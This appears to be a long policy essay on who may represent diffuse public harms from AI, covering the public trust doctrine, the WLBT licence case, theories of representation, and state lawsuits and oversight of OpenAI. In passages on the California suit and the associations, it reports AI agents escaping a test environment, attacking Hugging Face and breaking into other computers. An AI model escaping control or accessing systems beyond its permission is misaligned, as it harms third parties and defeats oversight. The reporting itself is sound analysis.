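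In the Mono Lake case, a court applied the doctrine to an accumulative harm. In 1940 California gave Los Angeles permits to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that fed Mono Lake, because officials believed they had no power to refuse. The lake's surface shrank by about a third, and one of its islands became a peninsula, which let coyotes reach the gulls that nested there. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that the state must consider the public trust when it allocates water and "protect public trust uses whenever feasible". This duty continued after the state had issued the permits, so Los Angeles had no permanent right to take water in ways that harmed the lake.

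The court required the state to reconsider the allocation, which officials had made without taking the lake into account. It did not order the city to stop diverting water, because people in Los Angeles needed drinking water. In 1994 the state's water board restricted the diversions and set a target level of about 6,392 feet above sea level, which the lake had still not reached twenty years later.

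In California, any member of the public can bring a claim of harm to the trust, and the court examines what the trustee did. Suppose a tax authority with a similar duty replaced its public guidance pages with a chatbot. It would have to show that it had considered the loss of a single text that everyone could read, and that it had kept one available if it reasonably could. It could not defend itself by pointing out that no taxpayer had received a wrong answer.

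### A duty still needs someone to enforce it

Who may enforce a public trust depends on the court. In *Paepcke v. Public Building Commission* (1970), the Supreme Court of Illinois let residents sue over public parkland without showing any special stake in it. Fifty years later, the group Protect Our Parks objected in federal court to the use of Chicago parkland for Barack Obama's presidential centre. Amy Coney Barrett, then an appeals judge, held that the group had no standing to bring its public trust claim there, although Illinois courts would have heard the same claim.

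*Juliana v. United States* tested whether the doctrine could apply to climate change. In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels, arguing among other things that it was failing as a trustee of the atmosphere. The trial judge accepted in 2016 that the federal government could have trust duties, although another federal court had rejected the idea in 2012. In 2020 an appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. It accepted that some plaintiffs had suffered personal injuries that federal policy contributed to, but held that judges could not design and supervise a plan to phase out fossil fuels. The case ended in 2025 without a trial.

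*Held v. Montana* went better for its 16 young plaintiffs. A state law prohibited agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of Montana struck the law down 6 to 1. The plaintiffs had shown harm to themselves, and it did not matter that many other people suffered similar harm or that Montana's emissions were a small part of the world's total.

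*Held* supports the public trust doctrine less than it may seem to, because the court relied on Montana's constitution, which guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". Few constitutions, if any, contain a comparable right to reliable public knowledge. The remedy was also modest, since officials may now consider emissions but can still approve the mine. An advocate for shared knowledge would probably do best to seek a similarly modest remedy, because a court is more likely to strike down a rule that forbids an agency to consider the effects of its chatbot on public information than to order a government to restore public debate.

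### Extending the trust to knowledge and public debate

Huq proposes a new kind of public trust for personal data, such as a phone's location history. A city would pass an ordinance declaring that the public is the beneficial owner of data the city's residents produce. Companies would keep the data on their own servers and could still use it commercially, but they might have to pay a fee for the residents' benefit, refrain from training facial recognition systems on people's pictures, or share location data with health officials during an epidemic. A public official acting as "data trustee" could require companies to explain how they use the data and sue over violations. Private individuals might also be able to sue.

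Some cities have taken steps in this direction. Barcelona requires a company that runs a bicycle-sharing scheme to give the city the data it collects, and New York has required ride-hailing companies since 2019 to report the time, place and fare of each trip. But New York does not claim to own the data, and neither arrangement covers what people know or say. An argument for extending the trust to shared knowledge and public debate would need these steps:

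1. Shared knowledge and public debate are public by nature, because many people create them together and everyone can benefit.
2. Private control can ruin them.
3. The state can act as their trustee.
4. The state therefore has a duty to protect them, and courts can enforce it.

The first step fairly describes a site such as Stack Overflow, whose value comes from millions of contributions by different people. Huq makes a similar point about personal data, which is worth little until somebody combines it. However, the state does not own these goods. Illinois could hold the bed of Lake Michigan in trust because it owned it, but programmers own what they write on Stack Overflow and license it for anyone to reuse.

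For data, Huq replies that companies don't own the underlying facts either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that nobody could claim copyright in the names and numbers in an ordinary telephone directory. A company would therefore struggle to argue that a public trust had taken its property. But if nobody can own a fact, it is also hard to see how a city comes to own it by passing an ordinance.

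A better reply is that a trust can rest on the state's power over a resource, whether or not the state owns it. *Proprietary and Sovereign Public Trust* (2019) describes the doctrine as an inherent limit on sovereign authority. For example, the Supreme Court treated wild animals as the common property of a state's people in 1896, then overruled that decision in 1979 and dismissed state ownership of wildlife as a fiction. States continue to protect wildlife anyway. On this view, the trust could cover a government's decisions about its own archives, statistics and voting information. A private website would remain outside it unless the government had some power over what happened to the site.

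The second step answers the objection that knowledge, unlike water, doesn't run out. Huq argues that courts also use the doctrine to prevent private use from spoiling a resource, and that misuse of data can spoil public life even though the data remain. Mono Lake is a closer comparison. Los Angeles took water from the streams that fed the lake, not from the lake itself. Chatbots similarly leave the old answers on Stack Overflow in place but draw away the questions and corrections that would have kept the site useful. But Los Angeles needed a state permit to divert the streams, whereas programmers don't need permission to ask a chatbot. The state's breach would therefore have to be a failure to intervene, which is harder to establish than a bad permit.

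The third step is the most dangerous because the state may itself be the threat. A state that holds public debate in trust can give it away or neglect it, as it could a lake, but it can also use its position against opponents, for example by deciding that false statements damage the trust and acting first against those about the governor. To limit this risk, Huq proposes that officials have no direct access to the data, that the trustee police the state as well as companies, and that judges examine official decisions. Fahey and Fernandez (2026) propose legal and technical ways to give the public more control over data that the government already holds.

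These safeguards deal with misuse of data better than with control of speech. Huq suggests that a social media company might have to show that its network does not help spread false political information. He argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts a state less when it acts as the owner of data than when it acts as a regulator. This argument is probably the weakest part of the proposal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as protected expression, and said that a state may not interfere merely to improve the balance of ideas. A state would probably face the same limit even if it were called the owner of the data.

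Even if all three premises held, a court would need some way to recognise a breach. Officials could express their duty to Mono Lake as a water level, but public debate has no comparable measure. Huq argues that judges can instead review how a trustee reaches a decision. Some American courts ask only whether a law clearly permits a new use of trust property. Others take a "hard look" at the trustee's reasons, or weigh factors such as how much public control remains and how the change affects existing users. A judge could apply any of these tests to the tax authority's chatbot without measuring the health of the epistemic commons.

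Critics also object to giving judges this power. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill has warned of a democratic deficit when unelected judges overrule elected officials. Huq replies that a democracy need not put every institution under politicians' direct control, and that few people would want elected leaders to have unlimited power over the police or the running of elections. Huq is right, but this argument doesn't settle how much power judges should have. His proposal partly avoids the problem, because an elected body would create the trust and set its terms.

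Another legal scholar, Richard Lazarus, argued in 1986 that modern environmental statutes had largely overtaken the doctrine, and that lawyers should stop relying on an old fiction about property. His objection has less force here because there are far fewer statutes on public knowledge than on pollution, but it still raises the question of why a legislature would create a trust when it could simply impose the duties it wants. Huq thinks a trust adds a permanent supervisor who can follow what happens to the data later and go to court. But a statute could give a regulator the same job, as some American environmental laws do by appointing officials as trustees to recover damages for injured natural resources.

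The case for extending the public trust doctrine is therefore good when the state is deciding what to do with public information it already controls. It is much weaker for private websites, and weaker still for rules about what people may say.

### The television station in Jackson, Mississippi

The closest precedent for a public trust in information comes from broadcasting. WLBT was a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, and almost 45% of the people in its main service area were Black. *Changing Channels* (Mills, 2004) reports that in the early 1960s the station had no Black employees and broadcast Sunday services only from a white church. Its manager, Fred Beard, argued on air that the University of Mississippi should not have to admit its first Black student, James Meredith. Viewers complained that in 1955 the station had interrupted a programme featuring the civil rights lawyer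 Thurgood Marshall with a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, then had a rule called the fairness doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court later described it as requiring stations to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage. Medgar Evers, a civil rights leader in Mississippi, repeatedly asked WLBT for time to reply to segregationist programmes. He complained to the FCC when the station refused, but the FCC did little.

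WLBT's licence came up for renewal in 1964. Everett Parker, who ran the United Church of Christ's Office of Communication, trained local white residents to monitor the station for a week in March. His office and two Black civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, then petitioned the FCC to refuse the renewal, saying they represented "all other television viewers in the State of Mississippi".

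The FCC replied that they had no standing, because they could claim no greater injury than the rest of the public. It recognised only two kinds of injury, economic loss and electrical interference with another station's signal. One odd result was that in 1958 a court had let Philco, an electronics manufacturer, oppose the renewal of a television licence because the station's parent company sold competing products. Courts let businesses intervene on the theory that they would argue for the public interest, but *The Law of Administrative Standing and the Public Right of Intervention* found evidence that some had not.

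The FCC nevertheless thought the complaints about WLBT were serious. It renewed the station's licence for one year instead of the usual three, on condition that the station stop discriminating. It did not hold a hearing, and the viewers appealed.

### Letting viewers speak

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the viewers in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, reasoned that the FCC could not watch thousands of stations by itself. Rival broadcasters had little reason to object to a station's renewal, since a weak competitor suited them and they might want the same favour at their own. If viewers could not object either, there might be nobody to tell the FCC what a station was doing.

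Burger also explained that a broadcaster owed the public legally enforceable duties in return for free and exclusive use of "a limited and valuable part of the public domain". The owner of a newspaper could run it on a whim, but a broadcast licence was "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty". In the terms of the doctrine, the airwaves were the resource, viewers were the beneficiaries, and the station was the trustee, supervised by the FCC.

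The court did not let every viewer in. It left the FCC to write rules for choosing representatives, with this guidance:

- They should be responsible spokesmen for groups with real roots in the station's community. Civic associations, professional societies, unions, churches and educational institutions were all possibilities.
- They had to make specific factual allegations which, if true, would suggest that renewal was against the public interest.
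- They could not use the proceedings to pursue private interests.
- The FCC could limit their number, compare how useful different petitioners would be, and combine petitions that made the same points.

The judges applied this cautiously even in the case before them. They required the FCC to admit at least one petitioner but did not say which ones qualified. They recognised that private interests might pose as defenders of the public, and thought the FCC could deal with this through its rules.

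The FCC had feared that a "host of parties" would overwhelm it. The court answered that this rarely happens because taking part is so expensive. No further groups came forward in the WLBT case. But the fear had some basis, since the FCC had let almost anyone intervene before 1939 and had tightened its rules when the number of participants threatened its work. Cost is also a poor way to select representatives, because it discourages poor communities as well as nuisance petitions. Henry and Smith had the support of a national church.

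### Winning the right to speak, then having to win again

The FCC held its hearing in Jackson in May 1967. It required the viewers to prove most of their case, and the official in charge dismissed their week of monitoring as "worthless". The commissioners voted five to two to renew the station's license for a full three years (*In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co*, 1968). They found one proven breach of the fairness doctrine, a series of paid announcements in 1962 that blamed communists for racial agitation, and treated it as an isolated mistake. They also credited the station for since putting more Black people on air.

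The FCC's criticism of the monitoring had some merit. The study covered seven days of a three-year licence and consisted largely of lists and summaries of programmes. Still, the lists showed Black participation in only two local programmes that week, and the FCC had no better record of its own.

Burger was much angrier in his second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969). He wrote that the court had not meant the FCC to treat public representatives as "interlopers". He compared them to witnesses who bring evidence of an offence to the police, who must then investigate. The station had the burden of showing why it deserved a new licence. The court thought the FCC's handling of the case was beyond repair, so it cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applications. The station's owner could apply again, because the court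 blamed the FCC for the conduct of the hearing.

A nonprofit with a racially mixed board took over temporarily in 1971, according to the Historical Marker Database's *WLBT-TV*. The following year it appointed William Dilday as general manager, the first Black person to run a commercial network-affiliated station. Within a year he had raised the share of Black employees from 15% to 35%, and by 1977 the station was earning a profit of $500,000 on revenue of $3.7 million (UCC Media Justice's *Honoring the Life of William H. Dilday, Jr., WLBT General Manager*). Five groups competed for the permanent licence until they settled in 1979, more than fifteen years after the original petition, and a majority Black-owned group took over. Henry, whom the station had once refused airtime, became its chairman. The owners merged the station into a larger chain in 2000 because, their chief executive said,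 they could no longer compete with bigger groups.

### How later groups used the right

The 1966 ruling gave community groups bargaining power. Mills describes how new public interest law firms challenged licences around the country and negotiated fairer hiring. A station that wanted a quick renewal had a good reason to settle, even if the challenge was unlikely to succeed.

Petitioners could also abuse that leverage by demanding money to withdraw. By 1990 the FCC had barred them from receiving more than their legitimate and prudent expenses in return for withdrawing. This limit is a sensible safeguard for any process that lets people speak for a shared interest, because paying the representative doesn't benefit the people she represents.

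A successful challenge could also reduce the range of opinion on air. WXUR, a radio station in Media, Pennsylvania, broadcast the conservative preacher Carl McIntire and others who shared his views. Local groups opposed renewing its license, and the FCC refused to renew it, partly because the station had breached the fairness doctrine. The appeals court upheld the refusal in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* in 1972, with one judge dissenting on free speech grounds. The FCC may have applied its rules correctly, but it silenced an unpopular broadcaster with the same power that had removed a segregationist one in Mississippi.

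Listeners had less success when they asked for particular kinds of programme. Groups including fans of classical music challenged the FCC's policy of leaving radio formats to the market. They won at the D.C. Circuit in *WNCN Listeners Guild v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), but the Supreme Court reversed the decision two years later. In 1987 the FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine, the rule that had mattered most in Jackson, though viewers could still object to licence renewals.

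Federal courts also became stricter about who could appeal. In *Rainbow/PUSH Coalition v. FCC* (2003), the same appeals court dismissed a civil rights organisation's challenge to television deals the FCC had approved, because the group's members had not shown a concrete injury of their own. Viewers in a station's area can still ask the FCC to refuse to renew its licence. If the FCC ignores them, as it did in 1965, they may now find it much harder to get a judge to intervene.

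### What carries over to AI

By Burger's reasoning, an AI developer is closer to a newspaper than to a television station because it does not use a scarce channel lent by the state, so its chatbot is not a public trust merely because millions of people use it. A fairness doctrine for chatbots would also serve voters poorly. They need accurate accounts of what each party proposes, and giving every claim equal time would not provide those.

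Some AI systems do depend on something the public grants. Suppose an election authority hires a company for three years to run a chatbot that answers voters' questions. Before renewing the contract, the authority could invite voters' organisations to submit their own tests and require the company to explain any wrong deadlines the chatbot gave. The company would have to defend its record, as Burger said a broadcaster must. The authority would have this leverage because it could hire someone else, so it would not need to claim that it owns public debate.

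Where no contract or licence exists, a legislature can still copy the procedure by letting representative groups take part in a regulator's review without proving injury, and by requiring the regulator to investigate credible evidence they bring. It should also say who has to prove what, because the viewers in Jackson won the right to a hearing but then lost at that hearing because of the burden of proof.

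The EU's complaint rules for general-purpose AI models resemble the FCC's position before 1966. They give a formal role to businesses that build on a model, like the one Philco had, but not to voters. Burger rejected a similar arrangement for viewers in Jackson because he did not believe Congress had meant public participation to stop at "writing letters to the Commission".

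## Choosing a representative and holding it to account

The viewers who challenged WLBT's licence claimed to speak for every other television viewer in Mississippi, but the others had not elected them and could not dismiss them. Anyone who speaks for a shared interest in reliable knowledge or fair elections is in much the same position.

### What makes someone a representative

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two common views of what makes someone a representative. The authorisation view defines a representative as someone to whom others have given the right to act for them, as a client does when hiring a lawyer. The accountability view defines a representative as someone who must answer to them afterwards, as a councillor answers to voters. Pitkin thought both incomplete because neither describes what representatives should do while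 in the role. In her view, they should act in people's interest and be responsive to them. They may go against people's wishes, but then owe them a good explanation.

Diffuse harms make it difficult to choose a representative and hold it to account. Dutch voters, for example, never chose anyone to complain about chatbots on their behalf. Next year's voters cannot instruct a representative, and neither can readers who don't know that a news app has put them in a group.

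Michael Saward, another political theorist, analyses the claims people make to represent others, whether or not anyone elected them. In *The Representative Claim* (2010) he breaks such a claim into parts. Suppose the director of a nonprofit tells a regulator that her organisation speaks for voters who want neutral advice. She is the maker of the claim, the organisation is its subject, and the regulator is the audience. The object is "voters who want neutral advice", which is how she portrays the actual electorate, or what Saward calls the referent. Some of those voters would rather have a chatbot tell them whom to vote for. An overseer should look for such differences between how a claim portrays people and what they actually want.

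Saward argues that a claim to represent people gains legitimacy when they accept it. Unelected representatives can therefore be legitimate, but a voter's silence does not count as acceptance if the voter has never heard of the nonprofit. What Jennifer Rubenstein calls "surrogate accountability" can help when people cannot hold a representative to account themselves. A third party, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, punishes or removes the representative on their behalf. The third party needs a standard to judge by, which a published statement of interest like the one for Dutch voters can provide.

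Gaikwad and colleagues cite the city planner Paul Davidoff for a more basic objection, that there is no single public interest to represent. In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), Davidoff argued that an official city plan always favours some residents' values over others', so different groups should have their own planners and put forward rival plans. He expected rival plans to show the public its alternatives, make the official agency work harder, and require critics to produce better plans rather than only criticise.

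This point is stronger for some harms than for others. Hardly anybody benefits when a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline. But in the town whose newspaper closes because residents prefer a free chatbot, someone who speaks for "the town" has to leave out either those who miss the council reports or those who never read them. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest a simple check, the "standing gap", which is the difference between the groups that a document says it concerns and the groups that actually had members, witnesses or drafters involved in it. If a complaint about rural voters comes from a committee with no rural members, the overseer should at least ask how the committee knows what those voters want.

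Four kinds of representative are realistic options, and none does well on every count.

| Representative | Mandate | Expertise | Money | Independence | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public official, such as an attorney general | A statute and often an election | Strong on law, usually has to hire technical experts | Public budget, sometimes a share of what a lawsuit recovers | Independent of companies in principle, but tied to a party and to local voters | Voters, at the next election |
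| Appointed guardian | A statute that defines the interest | Depends on the appointment | Public budget, which politicians can cut | Depends on who appoints and for how long | The appointing body, or a legislature that abolishes the office |
| Association | Its own statutes and members | Often deep, on one subject | Donations, grants and fees | Depends on its funders | Its members, if they have a vote |
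| Citizens' panel | Random selection and the convenor's brief | Little at first, then whatever witnesses supply | The convenor | Members have no career at stake, but the convenor sets the agenda | The panel dissolves |

### Attorneys general and the people of a state

An American state can sue to protect its residents under the doctrine of parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country". In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia sued over fumes from smelters in Tennessee that were destroying forests and crops in Georgia. The state owned hardly any of the damaged land, but the Supreme Court held that it had its own interest in the earth and air of its territory. Under the modern test, from *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), a state must assert an interest apart from those of particular private people, and the harm must affect a substantial part of its population.

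This almost reverses the rule for private plaintiffs, under which a voter's suit fails in federal court if everyone else shares her grievance. A state's suit fails if the grievance really belongs only to a private individual. A state attorney general is therefore the most promising person to bring a diffuse harm before an American court, if the conduct breaks some law.

Attorneys general have so far used this position in less encouraging ways. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly under consumer protection statutes. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, above all to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged or assisted violence and suicide,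 gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, fed delusions and damaged users' critical thinking. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of losing control of AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

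Most of these are individual or collective harms. The damage to critical thinking comes closest to a harm to the epistemic commons, and the Florida Attorney General had already alleged in a June complaint that "users have lost critical thinking skills". But damage to each user's own reasoning is still a sum of private losses. The claims about rogue agents concern the public at large, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Apart from those claims, eight officials who could speak for whole populations spoke mostly for people who could sue for themselves, as four people did through private lawyers on the same day. Consumer law encourages this because it concerns how a business treated its customers.

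California's suit of November 2026 comes closer to addressing a diffuse harm. That July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a networked computer, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The other targets it lists include informational websites that the public trusts. It alleges unauthorised access to these sites rather than a decline in what people know, but the attorney general did not have to present an injured reader to make that claim.

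### Who speaks for all of humanity

Charity law gives attorneys general a second basis for intervening. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who misuse its assets, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous or too loosely defined to act, so the law gives this task to a public official.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity". Of those beneficiaries, only Delaware's voters can remove her.

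She and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, spent more than a year on the case. OpenAI dropped its original plan, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a new one. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the company as long as it holds a special class of shares. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

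These powers over the company are probably worth more to the public than the nonprofit's grants. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The agreement also shows how a representative's loyalties can be divided. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' other duties, and Bonta listed this among the concessions he had won (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The promise is good for Californian jobs and tax revenue but has no obvious benefit for the rest of humanity, whom the mission is meant to serve. This route also would not work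 against an ordinary company such as Google, which has no charitable assets of this kind for an attorney general to protect.

### Appointed guardians

The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed a guardian for nature in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which he wrote while the Mineral King case was before the Supreme Court. Courts already appointed guardians for people who could not manage their own affairs, and companies went to court through human agents. Stone thought people could represent a forest or a river in the same way. A court would appoint a "friend" of the river, perhaps an environmental organisation. The friend could inspect the river, sue in its name, have the court count the damage to the river itself, and spend any compensation on restoring it.

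Stone answered the objection that nobody can know what a river wants by saying he could tell when his lawn needed water more reliably than the Attorney General could tell when the United States needed to appeal a judgment. Dry grass shows that a lawn needs water, but public debate gives no comparable sign of what it needs. A guardian's judgments would be easier to defend if it had a narrower charge, such as protecting the accuracy of voting information or the survival of public archives.

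New Zealand put a version of Stone's idea into law in 2017, when an act recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people speak for the river. The Crown nominates one, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other, so the government cannot fill both posts with its own supporters. The two act jointly and must follow values set out in the act, and the settlement set aside NZ$30 million for the river's health. The iwi had fought over the river for more than a century and had a developed tradition about what it needs. A parliament that wanted two guardians for public knowledge could choose one itself and let librarians or universities choose the other, but those groups have no comparable agreed tradition about what public knowledge needs.

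Other guardians speak for people who don't exist yet. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot stop a project. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway relief road near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The Welsh first minister cancelled the road in 2019, citing the cost and the environment, so it's hard to say how much difference she made.

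Offices with more power have lasted less well. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could demand information from public bodies and was entitled to time to comment on bills, which could delay them. Members came to resent the expense and the interference. They did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law. Hungary's first commissioner took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints and press for a halt to environmental damage. From 2012, the government's reforms made the post a deputy's job inside the general ombudsman's office, with weaker independent powers. These three cases suggest, but don't prove, that a legislature will more easily tolerate a guardian whose advice it can ignore. Designers of such an office should set its term and budget in a law that a simple majority cannot quickly change.

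### Associations

Associations are often the first to notice a diffuse harm and the easiest to involve. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that it valued their voice but that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the campaigner Bracy credits her side with Bonta's involvement. By Bonta's account, his investigation began about a year before the petition, so the petition may have influenced it but did not start it.

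Associations can also keep monitoring a company after officials have moved on. Eleven months after the agreement, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, compared OpenAI's conduct with its promises. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the safety committee had heard about the escaping agents before the attack. No attorney general had published a comparable review.

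The difficulty is deciding which associations to admit as representatives. European law offers two models: the European Court of Human Rights' test for climate associations and the EU's rules for qualified entities. For diffuse harms from AI, an overseer should ask who funds an association and who its members are.

A funding test should require each association to disclose its large donors and any interest those donors have in the outcome. A nonprofit that complains about one chatbot and takes most of its money from the maker of another may still be right, but the overseer needs to know about the funding. Companies can also use questions about funding against their critics. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring and asked about their links to Musk. Two of them, Encode and the Midas Project, denied that he was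 behind them. It would be fairer for the overseer to demand the same information from every applicant than to let the accused company choose whom to question.

The size of an organisation's membership is weaker evidence of public consent than it looks. An organisation with 10,000 members in a country of 10 million voters has the consent of one voter in a thousand. Membership matters more as a way for members to control the organisation, so an overseer should find out whether they can vote out the leadership and whether they include people who bear the harm. An expert group with no members could still be useful as a witness, but not as the public's representative.

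### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives ordinary people the time and information to form a considered view. The organiser selects them partly at random, usually adjusting for age, sex, education and similar characteristics, and pays them to attend. They question experts, discuss the subject in small groups and write recommendations.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two such juries in Manchester and Coventry. The 18 members of each jury spent five days weighing accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions against less accurate ones that could. For strokes and kidney transplants, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. For job applications and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. This difference would not have shown up in answers to a survey question about "AI" in general.

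The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a larger panel on facial recognition and similar technologies in 2020. Its 50 members deliberated for about 60 hours and called for stronger legislation, minimum standards and an independent body to enforce them. No public authority had to reply to its recommendations. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research that found that most efforts to involve the public in AI likewise inform or consult people without giving them a share in the decision.

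Companies have also convened panels. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. Majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive effect and accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers if users knew. The sample was large and the academic partner was reputable, but the findings concern how a company should design its product. A panel convened by an overseer might have asked what people lose when others stop posting answers in public.

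Random selection also misses small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a purely random panel of 50 includes none of its members is

$$(1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A convenor can reserve places for groups it knows about, but not for readers whom only a news app's software has grouped together.

A panel cannot investigate a company or argue a case over several years, so it is better suited to instructing someone who can. Each year, for instance, a panel of voters could review a representative's statement of interest, question her about what she had done, and recommend whether the overseer should keep her. This would provide some of the authorisation and accountability that Pitkin described, from people who resemble the electorate and have had time to think about her work.

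### How representatives fail

People most fear that industry will capture the representative, and money is only one way this happens. California's attorney general chooses the experts who review major changes at OpenAI and has since sued the company, although the requirement that OpenAI's nonprofit reimburse the state for those experts looks compromising. Relying on the company for information is a greater weakness. In the 2025 memorandum, Attorney General Bonta said he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him. In his complaint a year later, he accused the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. An overseer should therefore give the representative power to obtain documents and test systems independently, and should pay for this through a levy on all large developers. Shared personnel are another sign of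 capture. Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the company's board, even after the nonprofit appointed a second director who did not (*OpenAI Report Card*).

Partisan use is harder to detect, because a politician can have both a party motive and a good case. Of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October, only Arizona's was not a Republican, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Two months earlier, 15 Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (State AG Report, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*). But a bipartisan group of 44 had warned AI companies about harm to children in 2025 (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). California's Democratic attorney general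 made similar allegations about rogue agents. Politicians in both parties evidently share the concern, even if the lawsuits have not been joint.

Elections would be a much harder case. If chatbots hardly ever recommend one party, an official from that party has a strong reason to complain, while one from the favoured party doesn't. The safeguard is to set the test and the threshold before anyone knows whom the results will help, and to apply them to every major chatbot. For complaints about elections, an overseer should also prefer a representative who doesn't stand for election.

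A representative can also accept a settlement that benefits her and not the public. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (April 2026) asked the state's Executive Council for permission to hire a private law firm for a case against OpenAI, without a procurement process and for a contingent fee, meaning a share of any money recovered. The office argued that the case would be novel, complex and expensive, and a small state may have no other way to take on such a company. But suppose the fee is 20% and OpenAI offers either $50 million, or $10 million plus a promise to publish its error rates every year. The firm would earn $10 million from the first offer and only $2 million from the second, even though the second might be far better for the public. Paying lawyers by the hour removes this temptation. If they are paid a share instead, a judge or the overseer should publish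 the proposed settlement terms and hear objections before approving them. The FCC's rule against paying petitioners more than their expenses served a similar purpose.

A representative's inaction is easy to overlook because it makes no news, and a representative that acts in private can look inactive. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public learned this only because of a trial between Musk and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the committee was using its powers. A representative should have to publish what it has done each year, and answer well-supported requests for action within a fixed time, giving reasons. If it refuses or misses the deadline, another qualified representative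 should be able to take up the matter.

The opposite problem is too many claims. The eight complaints share counsel and long identical passages, and with Florida's suit they put many of the same claims before courts in nine states. Texas has since filed its own (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Repetition gives the states protection against one bad judgment, but it does the same for weak claims. If each court had a 10% chance of wrongly ruling against a company, and the courts erred independently, eight suits would produce at least one wrong ruling with a probability of

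$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

Different courts could also order incompatible changes to the same chatbot. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 attorneys general were jointly investigating OpenAI. Their joint investigation is a better model for gathering evidence. An overseer can go further by keeping a public register of complaints, combining those about the same conduct, and naming a lead representative, while leaving other representatives free to object to a settlement.

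### When to appoint two

Davidoff's objection is a reason to think that some disputes need two representatives who disagree. Each would put a different view of the public's interest to the overseer, with similar funding and equal access to the evidence. The guardians of the Whanganui are not an example of this, because they have to act together.

Whether a second representative is worthwhile depends on who might oppose the complaint. If only the company and its investors would want it to fail, as with a complaint about false registration deadlines, one representative is enough, since the company will make its own case. A second would double the cost, make a clear error look controversial, and give the company someone to fund.

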